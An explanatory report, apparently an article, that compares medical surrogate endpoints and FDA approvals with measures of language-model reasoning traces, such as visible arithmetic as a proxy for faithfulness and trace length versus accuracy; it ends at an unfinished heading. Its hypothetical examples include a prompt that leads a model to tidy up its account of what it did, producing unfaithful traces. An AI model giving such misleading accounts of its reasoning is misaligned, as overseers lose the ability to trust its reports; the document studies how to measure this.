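Suppose that, across many past prompts, each 10-point rise in visible arithmetic predicted a 2-point rise in faithfulness, with a margin of 6 points either way. The threshold would be a 30-point rise in arithmetic, which predicts a 6-point gain in faithfulness and so puts the lower end of the margin at zero. With a margin of 15 points, the threshold would be 75 points. The model in the example already shows arithmetic in 30% of its traces, so a prompt could add at most 70 points, and the measure could never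 support a claim of improved faithfulness for that model.

The threshold is useful in practice because it is in the surrogate's own units, so a doctor can compare it with what drugs actually achieve. The size of the threshold depends on the amount of evidence as well as on the surrogate, because more data from past trials usually narrow the margin. A statistically significant effect may also be too small to matter to patients.

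The threshold is also reliable only if the next intervention resembles the earlier ones. With the 6-point margin, the arithmetic prompt's 60-point rise in visible arithmetic predicts a gain in faithfulness of 6 to 18 points, so the prompt would have easily passed the threshold. A developer who trusted that prediction would have adopted the prompt, which actually lowered faithfulness by 8 points.

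### Principal surrogacy

Prentice's fourth condition compares patients who had the same reading under different treatments, and these may be different kinds of patient. In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin sought to compare the same people under both treatments. Each patient has two potential readings, *S*(1) with the treatment and *S*(0) without it, and two potential outcomes, *Y*(1) and *Y*(0). *Informed decision‐making* explains that Frangakis and Rubin group patients by their pair of potential readings. A patient's pair does not depend on which treatment the patient actually gets, so any difference in outcome within a group is an effect of the treatment.

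Their first requirement, causal necessity, is that the treatment can affect the outcome only where it affects the surrogate. On average,

E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *S*(1) = *S*(0)] = 0.

In *Evaluating Causal Effect Predictiveness of Candidate Surrogate Endpoints*, Gilbert and Hudgens turned the idea into a measure of how well the treatment's effects on the surrogate predict its effects on the outcome. *Surrogacy Validation for Time-to-Event Outcomes with Illness-Death Frailty Models* (Roberts, Elliott and Taylor, 2022) describes a version in which a good surrogate must also meet the converse requirement that patients whose reading changes should, on average, have a different outcome.

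Principal surrogacy can distinguish cases that the earlier tests cannot. Suppose two language models, A and B, both produce the percentages in the arithmetic example, and the prompt never causes either model to leave out arithmetic it would otherwise include. The 1,000 questions then fall into three groups. The last two columns give the number of faithful traces without the prompt and with it.

| Where the model shows arithmetic | Questions | Model A | Model B |
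|---|---|---|---|
| With and without the prompt | 300 | 240 → 180 | 240 → 240 |
| Only with the prompt | 600 | 360 → 360 | 380 → 300 |
| Neither | 100 | 60 → 40 | 40 → 40 |
| All questions | 1,000 | 660 → 580 | 660 → 580 |

For model A, faithfulness falls on the 400 questions where the prompt made no difference to the visible arithmetic and stays the same on the 600 where it did. This is the opposite of what principal surrogacy requires. For model B, the whole change in faithfulness occurs among the 600, so visible arithmetic meets the requirement. For both models, Prentice's fourth condition fails by 20 points and the proportion explained is −1.5.

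Medical researchers cannot fill in a table like this one, because one reading in each pair is always missing and they have to make assumptions about it. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that trial data cannot determine some of the quantities in their model. A developer of a language model can run every question both ways, but each question needs several runs, because the model usually chooses its words partly at random and may show arithmetic on one run and leave it out on the next.

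The method has a weakness even when the data are complete. In Model B, arithmetic qualifies as a principal surrogate, but on the questions where the prompt adds arithmetic, the number of faithful traces drops from 380 to 300. The requirements ensure that effects on the surrogate and the outcome occur together, but not that they have the same sign.

### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named and strictly defined the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the true endpoint, yet the treatment makes the true endpoint worse. They showed that the earlier definitions of a surrogate, including principal surrogacy, all allow this paradox. They conclude that knowing the signs of the first two effects is not enough to predict the sign of the treatment's effect on the true endpoint.

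Some later writers define the surrogate paradox more loosely. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, which gives the heart-rhythm drugs as its example, requires only that the surrogate be associated with better outcomes. CAST and the arithmetic prompt both fit this definition. CAST fits the stricter one only if suppressing extra beats does some good in itself, and the prompt fits it only if writing out arithmetic does.

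Tyler VanderWeele worked out conditions that are enough to rule the paradox out. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* presents them as three questions for anyone thinking of relying on a surrogate:

- Might the treatment harm the true endpoint directly, without going through the surrogate?
- Might the association between the surrogate and the true endpoint be due to confounding, that is, to something that affects both?
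- Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the true endpoint?

Direct harm from the prompt could account for all of model A's results. The prompt might, for example, encourage the model to tidy up its account of what it did. If writing out arithmetic makes a trace 20 points more likely to be faithful, and the direct harm makes it 20 points less likely, the two effects cancel in traces where the prompt adds arithmetic, and only the harm remains in the others.

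Confounding could explain the result for model B. Writing out arithmetic might lower faithfulness by about 13 points on every question, because the model invents some of the arithmetic. But the model might show arithmetic unprompted on questions it has to work out in the text, where its traces are mostly faithful anyway. Arithmetic would then correlate with faithfulness in both arms even though it lowers faithfulness.

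The last item on VanderWeele's list is the least obvious, but it could also explain model B's results. Suppose that on the 300 questions where the model always shows arithmetic, faithfulness would drop from 80% to 20% if the model left it out. On the 600 questions where the model shows arithmetic only with the prompt, arithmetic lowers faithfulness by 13 points, and on the last 100 it makes no difference. Averaged over all 1,000 questions, arithmetic improves faithfulness by 10 points. But the prompt adds arithmetic only where it lowers faithfulness, so the results meet the strict definition of the paradox even if the prompt has no other effect.

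Running the questions with and without the prompt cannot distinguish these two accounts of model B, because it doesn't show what happens to the 300 questions without arithmetic. A developer would have to change the arithmetic and keep the prompt the same. It would also help to look for groups of questions on which the measure behaves differently. *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) describes software that searches a trial for similar subgroups of patients, in which a surrogate accounts for more or less of a treatment's effect.

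Researchers can also write down conditions in terms of rates. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three that together rule out the paradox. For yes-or-no measures, they amount to:

- *P*(*Y* = 1 | *S* = 1, *Z*) ≥ *P*(*Y* = 1 | *S* = 0, *Z*) in both arms, so that the surrogate goes with better outcomes.
- *P*(*S* = 1 | *Z* = 1) ≥ *P*(*S* = 1 | *Z* = 0), so that the treatment does not lower the surrogate.
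- *P*(*Y* = 1 | *S*, *Z* = 1) ≥ *P*(*Y* = 1 | *S*, *Z* = 0) at each value of *S*, so that treated patients do no worse than untreated patients with the same reading.

The arithmetic example shows how the conditions work together. Suppose the traces produced with the prompt, 90% with arithmetic and 10% without, were faithful at the same rates as traces of the same kind produced without the prompt. Then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 60% = 78% of them would be faithful. The first two conditions guarantee that this figure is no lower than the original 66%. The remaining condition would guarantee that the true figure is at least 78%, but it fails because the prompt lowers the rate of faithfulness by 20 points for both kinds of trace. The true figure is therefore 58%.

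A developer can check the condition that fails only by measuring faithfulness under the new prompt, which would remove the need for a surrogate. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) offers criteria that researchers can test with observed data alone, but those data come from past treatments. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Hsiao and colleagues that varies how far a new study departs from earlier ones to see when the surrogate paradox appears.

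A surrogate can correctly predict a treatment's average effect and still miss harm to individuals. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) defines three harm rates: the share of people in whom the treatment worsens the surrogate, the share in whom the surrogate worsens the outcome, and the share in whom the treatment worsens the outcome. The paradox occurs when the third share is larger than the other two combined.

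If the prompt's direct damage to model A were 10 points instead of 20, overall faithfulness would rise from 66% to 68%, and a developer who relied on visible arithmetic would be right about the direction. If the prompt also never removed arithmetic, and arithmetic never made a trace less faithful, the first two harm rates would be zero. But on the 400 questions where the prompt leaves the arithmetic unchanged, the number of faithful traces would still fall from 300 to 260, so at least 40 questions that used to get a faithful trace no longer would.

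## Drug approval on surrogates: viral load, tumour growth and amyloid

Regulators rarely have enough past trials for a trial-level analysis. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often has to decide on a drug when only a few trials have measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and patients may die while it waits for more. Since 1992 it has been able to approve a drug provisionally and require the company to finish the research.

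### What each grade of surrogate permits

*Establishing a Public Resource for Acceptable Surrogate Endpoints* (Agyeman, Siegel and Leptak, 2022) explains which kind of FDA approval each grade of surrogate can support. A candidate surrogate cannot support any. A validated surrogate can support traditional approval, and a reasonably likely one can support only accelerated approval, provided the drug treats a serious condition and offers a meaningful advantage over existing treatments. After accelerated approval, the company must run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients benefit, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if they don't.

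Robert Temple, an FDA official, distinguished "validated" from "reasonably likely" surrogates in the 1980s, according to the Institute for Progress's *Proxy Praxis* (2025). The accelerated pathway followed at the height of the AIDS epidemic. It gives patients a promising drug years earlier, but some will take one that doesn't work. Surrogates are also common outside that pathway. FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* reports that 45% of new drugs approved between 2010 and 2012 were approved on a surrogate.

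### HIV: the cell count and the virus

Zidovudine, the first HIV drug, won approval in 1987 because it reduced deaths among people with AIDS. In its main trial, 19 of 137 patients on placebo died, compared with 1 of 145 on the drug. Doctors then wanted to know whether to start treatment before symptoms appeared. The obvious surrogate was the count of CD4 cells, which HIV destroys. Patients with low counts fell ill sooner, and zidovudine raised the count.

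The Concorde trial enrolled 1,749 people in Britain, Ireland and France who had HIV but no symptoms. Half were to start zidovudine immediately and half were to wait until their disease progressed. After three months, the median CD4 count, the surrogate, had risen by 20 cells per microlitre in the immediate group and fallen by 9 in the other, and the gap persisted. But starting immediately had no visible benefit for patients after three years. By then, 92% of the immediate group were alive, compared with 94% of those who waited, and 18% of each group had developed AIDS or died.

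Researchers later tested the CD4 count more directly with interleukin-2, which raises the count without attacking the virus. In ESPRIT, a trial of 4,111 patients, most of them already taking standard HIV drugs, interleukin-2 raised the average count by about 160 cells but did not significantly reduce serious infections or deaths.

Standard HIV drugs stop the virus from multiplying, and viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood, reflects that effect more directly. In a 1997 trial called ACTG 320, 1,156 patients took two older drugs with or without indinavir, which suppressed the virus much further. Of those on indinavir, 6% developed AIDS or died, compared with 11% of the rest. An international group later pooled 16 randomised trials and found that each tenfold fall in viral load over 24 weeks was associated with about half the risk of AIDS or death.

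By then the FDA had seen the same pattern in patients with high and low CD4 counts and on different drugs. It began to accept viral load for traditional approval too, generally asking for 48 weeks of results instead of the 24 it required for accelerated approval. Defenders of the change could point out that it would be unethical to leave patients on a weaker treatment to count deaths. Viral load's main weakness is that it doesn't measure a drug's long-term side effects.

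The statistical evidence for viral load as a surrogate was less complete than its later reputation suggests. Much of it was an association between viral load and disease in individual patients, and the international group warned that two trials with similar differences in viral load might show different effects on disease. The well-understood mechanism and the very large effects of combination treatment did much to make up for the missing statistical evidence.

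### Bevacizumab: a delay without longer life

Bevacizumab (Avastin) blocks the growth of the blood vessels that feed tumours. It had already extended life in advanced colorectal cancer, where median survival in its main trial rose from 15.6 to 20.3 months. For breast cancer that had spread, its maker, Genentech, relied on the E2100 trial, in which 722 patients took the chemotherapy drug paclitaxel with or without bevacizumab. The surrogate was progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Bevacizumab doubled the median from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Median overall survival was 26.7 months with bevacizumab and 25.2 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

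The FDA's advisers voted 5 to 4 against approving bevacizumab for breast cancer in December 2007, but the agency granted accelerated approval two months later. In the confirmatory trials, which mainly paired bevacizumab with different chemotherapy drugs than the original trial did, it delayed progression by only about one to three months and did not extend survival. In July 2010 the advisers voted 12 to 1 to recommend removing breast cancer from the drug's approved uses. Genentech contested the decision, and the FDA's commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, revoked the approval in November 2011.

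Genentech argued that paclitaxel might work better with bevacizumab than the other drugs did, and offered to run another trial of that combination if the approval stayed in place. European regulators kept the combination on the market. Supporters also argued that extra months without tumour growth are valuable in themselves, and that later treatments can hide an effect on survival. Hamburg replied that the drug could cause bleeding, heart failure and holes in the gut, and that nobody had shown that it helped these women live longer or better.

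*Proxy Praxis* attributes the FDA's overestimate of the drug's benefit to the surrogate. According to the Institute for Progress, progression-free survival predicts overall survival well in advanced colorectal cancer but poorly in breast cancer. This explains only part of the overestimate, because the drug's effect on progression-free survival also shrank in the later trials. Even if progression-free survival had predicted overall survival perfectly, the FDA would have overestimated the drug's benefit from E2100 alone.

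### Amyloid: approval against the advisers' vote

In Alzheimer's disease, the protein amyloid-beta builds up in plaques in the brain, and doctors can measure the plaques with a PET scan. Several companies have developed antibodies to remove the protein. Their trials usually track decline on the CDR-SB, an 18-point scale of memory and everyday functioning where higher scores are worse.

Biogen tested one of these antibodies, aducanumab, in two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE. It stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. When Biogen analysed the full data, patients on the high dose in EMERGE had declined 0.39 points less than those on placebo, but in ENGAGE they had declined 0.03 points more. The drug had cleared plaques in both trials.

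In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisers whether it was reasonable, given all the other data, to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes. In June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval anyway, because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients.

The usual defence is that the disease has few treatments and that earlier antibodies failed because they removed too little amyloid. Chen, Hutchison and colleagues (2026) make this case at length in *A review of evidence supporting amyloid beta reduction as a surrogate endpoint*. Several of them work for Biogen, and another, Geert Molenberghs, helped develop the trial-level method. They attribute the ENGAGE result to a few patients who declined extremely fast and to lower exposure to the full dose. That may be right, but researchers looked for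 an explanation only after seeing the result.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* reports that the FDA's own statistical reviewers found no association between changes in amyloid and the clinical results of the main trials. Three FDA advisers resigned. Medicare, facing a list price of $56,000 a year, restricted coverage to patients in approved trials. In January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the confirmatory trial, so the FDA never had to decide whether the drug had passed.

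Lecanemab, from Eisai and Biogen, received accelerated approval on the same surrogate in January 2023. Its confirmatory trial, CLARITY AD, had already reported results. Over 18 months, 1,795 patients with early disease declined by an average of 1.21 points on lecanemab and 1.66 on placebo, a difference of 0.45 points, or 27%. Scans showed brain swelling in 12.6% of patients on the drug and 1.7% on placebo. The FDA granted traditional approval in July 2023 on these clinical results, so lecanemab's approval no longer depends on amyloid. The European regulator first refused the drug because of its limited effect and side effects, but authorised it after re-examination.

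### Does removing amyloid predict slower decline?

The most direct test comes from Ren, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating amyloid-beta as a surrogate endpoint in trials of anti-amyloid-beta drugs*. They collected 39 comparisons with placebo from 23 trials of seven antibodies, and fitted a line relating each treatment's effect on amyloid to its effect on the CDR-SB. For a perfect surrogate, the line would pass through zero, have a slope other than zero, and leave no scatter around it. The estimated line was

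effect on CDR-SB = −0.03 + 1.41 × effect on amyloid,

with a 95% interval for the slope of 0.60 to 2.21 and a leftover variance of 0.02. On this line, a drug that lowers the amyloid reading by 0.3 units more than placebo should slow decline by about 0.45 points. A variance of 0.02 is a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the true benefit of such a drug could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.73 points, even if the line itself were exactly right.

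When Ren and colleagues analysed each drug separately, the estimates of the relationship became too uncertain to be useful. For lecanemab alone, the interval for the slope ran from −1.48 to 5.54. Borrowing information from the other drugs narrowed it to between 0.16 and 3.17, and gave moderate support for a relationship for lecanemab and aducanumab, but not for the remaining five drugs. Small numbers of trials explain some of this, but they don't easily explain the result for bapineuzumab, which had about as much data as lecanemab or aducanumab and still showed no clear relationship. The association also depended on the outcome used, and was weak for one standard cognitive test and absent for another.

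Chen and colleagues report a correlation of 0.78 between effects on amyloid and effects on the CDR-SB across treatment groups in trials of the newer antibodies. They acknowledge that a surrogate needs such a correlation but that the correlation is not sufficient, and that the correlation among individual patients is mostly modest. A large fall in one patient's amyloid is therefore a poor predictor of how that patient will do, even if amyloid helps to compare drugs.

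Ackley, Flanders and colleagues (2025), in *Reanalysis of the A4 Study to Formally Evaluate Amyloid Removal*, used data from 815 people in a trial of solanezumab to estimate that amyloid accounted for 23% of the drug's effect on decline, with an interval from −125% to 253%. Solanezumab removed very little amyloid and had almost no effect on decline, so there was little effect to apportion. The same method could be much more informative with patient-level data from trials of lecanemab or donanemab, another approved antibody.

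The reviews of 2026 focused mainly on how much the drugs help. Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* summarises an April review of 17 trials with 20,342 participants. It calls the effect on cognition and dementia severity at 18 months "trivial", and reports brain swelling in 119 of every 1,000 people on the antibodies, compared with 12 of every 1,000 on placebo. The reviewers concluded that removing amyloid does not seem to bring clinically meaningful benefits, and advised researchers to pursue other mechanisms.

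Many Alzheimer's researchers objected to the pooling. *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that only two of the 17 trials tested drugs still in use. Bart De Strooper of University College London said that mixing failed drugs with successful ones turned progress into "statistical noise". His colleague Robert Howard was less impressed by the individual trials and put their benefits at around 2% of the tests' range.

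*Pharmacological and Clinical Heterogeneity of Anti-Amyloid Monoclonal Antibodies in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Vamanu, Mastaleru et al., 2026) avoided some of this problem by including only late-stage trials of four plaque-targeting antibodies. Among 7,695 participants, the drugs slowed decline by 0.42 points on the CDR-SB. Lecanemab and donanemab account for most of this effect, which is close to the smallest difference researchers consider meaningful to patients.

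De Strooper's objection is a fair criticism of the average, but the average is also a poor test of the surrogate. A good surrogate would predict little or no benefit from a drug that removes hardly any amyloid, so pooling such a drug with stronger ones lowers the average benefit without showing that amyloid is a bad guide. Even if amyloid predicts the size of the benefit fairly well, the benefit could still be too small to justify the swelling, the infusions and the cost. On current evidence, amyloid looks like a useful but imprecise surrogate for one clinical scale, across the antibodies tested so far. It is a weak basis for approving a drug that works differently.

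### How much evidence stands behind the FDA's list

Since 2018 the FDA has published a table of the surrogates it has accepted or would accept. In *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), Joshua Wallach and colleagues checked 37 of them, covering 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. They searched for meta-analyses of clinical trials that compared a treatment's effect on the surrogate with its effect on a clinical outcome. They found none for 22 of the 37. Only three of the other 15 showed consistently strong associations, according to the Institute for Progress.

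A surrogate without a meta-analysis may still be good. FDA officials say that they also consider biological mechanisms, population studies and the agency's own analyses of trial data. But the table doesn't give the evidence for any entry, so an outsider can't tell which surrogates are well supported and which have simply been listed for a long time. For cancer surrogates, the Federation of American Scientists cites a review of 15 validation studies by the FDA, only one of which found a strong correlation with overall survival.

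### What the rules add to the statistics

A trial-level *R*² summarises past trials. Regulators also need rules for which future decisions it applies to and what to do if the next drug doesn't fit the pattern. The FDA's rules deal with both, though not always well.

The FDA accepts a surrogate for a stated context of use. Each row of its table of surrogates gives the disease, the patients, the type of approval and the type of drug. The tuberculosis row, for example, covers antimicrobial drugs for patients with active lung disease. The surrogate is a change in sputum cultures from positive to negative, and it supports only accelerated approval. For some other surrogates, the type of drug is listed as "mechanism agnostic", which is a much stronger claim because it applies however the drug works. Agyeman and colleagues explain that the FDA updates the table every six months and can upgrade or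 remove a surrogate as the science changes.

Companies can also ask the FDA to qualify a biomarker for use by any developer in a particular context. Qualification is slow and requires evidence from many trials. In 2013, researchers began trying to qualify bone density for use in osteoporosis trials. Although most of the data already existed, the FDA did not agree until December 2025.

The duty to confirm has been harder to enforce. Some companies had not enrolled any patients in their confirmatory trials more than a year after approval, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*. In 2022 Congress therefore let the FDA set conditions for these trials and require companies to have them under way before approval. Companies must also report progress about every 180 days, as the regulatory news service RAPS notes. The FDA issued draft guidance on the new rules in 2024 but had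 not finalised it by May 2026, according to Clinical Leader (2026). Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) describes a further draft, in which the FDA prefers clinical endpoints "when feasible" and treats surrogates as an alternative.

The duty also has a large gap, because it applies to accelerated approvals and not to every use of a surrogate. According to RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, most approvals of adult cancer drugs over the past two decades were regular approvals for additional uses, based on surrogates.

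The remaining safeguard is to withdraw the approval. Bevacizumab kept its breast cancer approval for 16 months after the advisers voted to remove it. The 2022 law gave the FDA a faster procedure, but the Institute for Progress reports that cancer drugs approved on surrogates typically stay on the market when later studies find no gain in survival.

None of these rules applies to language models, but a developer could adopt similar ones for a trace measure. They might define the context of use as "verifier score, for comparing prompts, on school mathematics, in this family of models", which would exclude using the score as a training target. If they released a new version because its score had risen, they would commit to checking faithfulness by a slower method before a fixed date, and decide in advance how large a drop in faithfulness would make them return to the old version.

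## Trace length and step counts

Length is the easiest trace measure to compute, so it is a natural first candidate for rules like these. Evidence since 2025 mostly suggests that longer traces are associated with more wrong answers, or that length alone makes little difference, though researchers once had good reasons to think longer traces were better. Very little of the recent evidence concerns faithfulness.

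### How length came to signal good reasoning

Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) found that language models solved many more problems when the prompt included worked examples with the intermediate steps written out. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) describes two later studies that suggested length itself helps. Yao Fu and colleagues (2023) improved accuracy on multi-step problems by choosing examples with more steps. Mingyu Jin and colleagues (2024) found that lengthening the steps in the examples also raised accuracy, and that even examples with incorrect reasoning could help if they were long enough.

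Later models trained to reason at length, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, tended to do better when they could write more. In 2025, a project called s1 improved accuracy by adding the word "wait" to the trace, which made the model continue and often recheck its work.

The idea that longer traces are better is now mostly of historical interest. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) reviews studies from 2025 in which accuracy fell as traces grew, or the shortest of several attempts was often the most accurate. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a 2026 survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues, describes an inverted U, in which accuracy rises with length up to a point and then falls. The older results came from interventions, in which prompts with more steps led to better answers. Those results weren't wrong, but they don't show that the longer of two traces from the same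 model is more likely to be right.

### Hard questions and long traces

Models write longer traces on hard questions and also get those questions wrong more often. Long traces will therefore look worse in any comparison that pools easy and hard questions, even if the extra writing does no harm.

*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to a set of mathematics problems into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93.3% in the third and fourth shortest groups and fell to 44.4% in the longest. Qwen3-30B-Thinking's accuracy varied little with length and was 84.4% in the longest group. An unusually long trace seems to indicate that DeepSeek-R1 is struggling, but it reveals very little about the Qwen model's performance. *ThinknCheck* (2026) found that the accuracy of a small model that checks factual claims rose and then fell as traces got longer, but warned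 that length was not the cause, because harder claims also had longer traces.

The remedy is to have the model answer each question several times and compare only traces of the same question. If *x*ᵢⱼ is the length of trace *j* on question *i*, and *y*ᵢⱼ is 1 when its answer is right and 0 otherwise, the within-question correlation is

corr(*x*ᵢⱼ − *x̄*ᵢ, *y*ᵢⱼ − *ȳ*ᵢ),

where *x̄*ᵢ and *ȳ*ᵢ are the averages for that question. A hard question can no longer distort the result, because its long traces count as long only if they exceed that question's own average.

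*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) made a similar adjustment and still found an inverted U between length and accuracy on questions that the model sometimes got right. Accuracy was highest when a trace was about as long as the average correct trace for the same question, or slightly shorter. Length hardly mattered on questions that were easy or nearly impossible for the model. The method probably exaggerates the peak a little, because it measures length relative to the average correct trace, and correct traces tend to be close to their own average.

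### Ten models, sixteen attempts at each question

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) applied the within-question method to ten reasoning models from 2025, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Each model answered 300 problems from American mathematics competitions and 198 difficult science questions. It answered every question 16 times, producing 4,800 mathematics traces and about 3,200 science traces per model.

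Besides length in characters, the researchers computed two other measures. The review ratio is the share of the text that checks, restates or backtracks instead of moving the argument forward. A language model did the labelling and agreed with human labels about 90% of the time. For the failed-step fraction, Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned each trace into a diagram of steps and marked the ones that belonged to abandoned attempts:

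failed-step fraction = abandoned steps / all steps.

If a model tries a trigonometric approach to the triangle problem for three steps, abandons it, and then solves the problem in seven steps with Pythagoras's theorem, the failed-step fraction is 0.3. Whether a step is labelled as failed doesn't depend on whether it is correct, so a trace can have a failed-step fraction of zero and still end with the wrong answer.

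Among traces for the same question, shorter ones were more often right for most models in both subjects. Traces with less review were also more often right, except that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in mathematics when it reviewed more. A lower failed-step fraction went with higher accuracy for all ten models in both subjects, making it the most consistent measure. These relationships were clearest on hard mathematics problems. On easier ones, some DeepSeek models did better with longer traces.

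In mathematics, nearly all the models were more accurate when the shortest route from the question to the answer contained more steps. A total step count is a mixed signal because it also includes steps in abandoned attempts, which are associated with lower accuracy.

Feng and colleagues then used the measures to choose answers. They sampled 64 traces for each science question and for each of 30 problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and kept the trace with the best score. On the AIME problems, choosing the trace with the lowest failed-step fraction raised accuracy by roughly 5 to 13% over a random choice. Choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least review also helped most models, but less. But on a set of older competition problems, choosing the shortest trace reduced the Qwen models' accuracy to zero. The researchers suspect those models had seen the problems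 in training.

Feng and colleagues' selection experiment chooses among finished traces without changing any of them. They present it as causal evidence, but selection would work just as well if abandoned steps were only a symptom of trouble, as extra heartbeats probably were in CAST.

Their other experiment did change the traces. They cut off 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from gpt-oss-120b, each just after an abandoned attempt. They then had the model continue eight times, with the attempt left in, deleted, or replaced by a short summary. The table shows how often the new endings reached the right answer.

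| Model and attempt | Left in | Deleted | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first abandoned attempt | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last abandoned attempt | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first abandoned attempt | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last abandoned attempt | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the attempt helped in every case, which is good evidence that a bad start can mislead a model even after it has backtracked. The size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary traces, because a sample of wrong traces will contain disproportionately many damaging attempts. Length alone can't explain the harm, because a short summary of gpt-oss-120b's first attempt was nearly as damaging as the full text.

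The researchers found no consistent relationship between average trace length and accuracy across models. Some models habitually double-check their work and still get the right answer. A developer deciding whether to replace one model with another can't learn much from their average lengths, even if length is informative within each model.

### More words for the same plan

Comparing traces for the same question controls for difficulty, but one attempt can still go worse than another. A model that picks a poor approach may write more while trying to rescue it. Wang and Reid therefore looked for pairs of traces in which the same model followed the same plan on the same question, but one trace was at least 1.5 times as long as the other. They did this for 25 models and used a language model to judge whether the plans matched.

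The ordinary correlation between length and accuracy was −0.25 for one small Qwen3 model. But when two traces followed the same plan, the longer one was correct only 0.5 percentage points less often across 13 independently trained reasoning models. In a family of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the longer trace was correct 1.9 points more often. On easier arithmetic problems, longer traces were also correct more often for some models without reasoning training. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8, confirmed the difference between the distilled models and the other reasoning models.

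Wang and Reid also had a model label the extra text without telling it which trace was right. Checking was more common when the longer trace was right than when it was wrong, but elaboration and restatement were not. This seems to contradict Feng and colleagues, who found that more review went with more errors. Most likely, models review more when an attempt is going badly, and holding the plan constant removes much of that effect. Feng and colleagues also counted restatement as review, and restatement doesn't seem to help.

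In a separate experiment, a model rewrote correct solutions in shorter and longer versions, and other models had to finish the problems from those versions. Padding a short version with fluent but irrelevant text left accuracy about the same. Real reasoning of roughly the same length gave accuracy 2 to 25 points higher than the padded version, depending on the model, so a word count misses a difference that affects accuracy.

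### Thinking past the right answer

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) studied what a model does after it first reaches the right answer. They cut each trace after every line, made the model answer immediately, and recorded the first point at which its answer was correct. They call any text after that point overthinking, which is verbose if the final answer is still right and harmful if it is wrong. In one of their examples, a model correctly works out that krill would decline if gulls disappeared from a food web, then changes its answer to herring, although its own explanation implies that herring would increase.

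Qwen3 scored 58.3% on the 2025 AIME when it ran to the end. If it had always stopped at its first correct answer, it would have scored 91.7%, using about 30 lines per problem instead of 373. Thinking still helped overall, because the model scored only 25% without it.

This stopping rule can't be used in practice because it requires the answer key. It also overstates the model's performance, because the model gets credit if any answer it considers along the way is right. Caldarella and colleagues argue that lucky guesses can't explain the pattern, because guessing should matter most on multiple-choice questions. Harmful overthinking was less common on those questions, at 11% of solved questions compared with 24% when the model had to supply its own answer. Their argument is reasonable against random guessing, but weaker if the model works through several plausible candidates.

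In models that reason about images, stopping the trace as soon as the answer had stayed the same for five lines cut the average length from 17.2 lines to 8.9. But harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4% of questions, and accuracy fell slightly.

Whether extra length helps can also depend on how a developer uses the answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compared models trained to write at different lengths. Beyond a certain length, the accuracy of a single answer levelled off or fell because answers varied more from one attempt to the next, but the model's most common answer kept improving. A developer who takes a majority vote might therefore prefer longer traces than one who asks only once.

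### A surrogate that passes the test and still misleads

An inverted U can mislead a developer even when length meets Prentice's condition that, once you know the surrogate, the treatment tells you nothing more about the outcome. Suppose that 50% of short traces are good, 80% of medium ones and 30% of long ones, where "good" can mean correct, faithful or anything else the developer wants. At first, half of the model's traces are short and half are medium. After a change in training, half are medium and half are long. The share of good traces goes from

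0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 80% = 65%

to

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%.

The training made traces longer and lowered their quality. But it did not change the quality of traces of a given length, so Prentice's condition holds exactly and length explains 100% of the training's effect on quality.

The arithmetic prompt in the earlier example misled the developer because it did damage that the measure couldn't detect. Here the measure captures everything, and the mistake is to assume that more is always better. That mistake would be easy to make because, among the original model's traces, the longer ones are better and none is long enough to show the decline.

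Average length can also stay the same while quality changes. Suppose short, medium and long traces have 500, 1,000 and 1,500 words. If a model switches from an even mix of short and long traces to only medium ones, the average remains 1,000 words but the share of good traces rises from 40% to 80%.

A developer who knew the whole curve and the new mix of lengths could have predicted the 55% correctly, but only if the curve stayed the same after the change. That is a strong assumption, given how much the curves for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-30B-Thinking differ.

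### What length reveals about faithfulness

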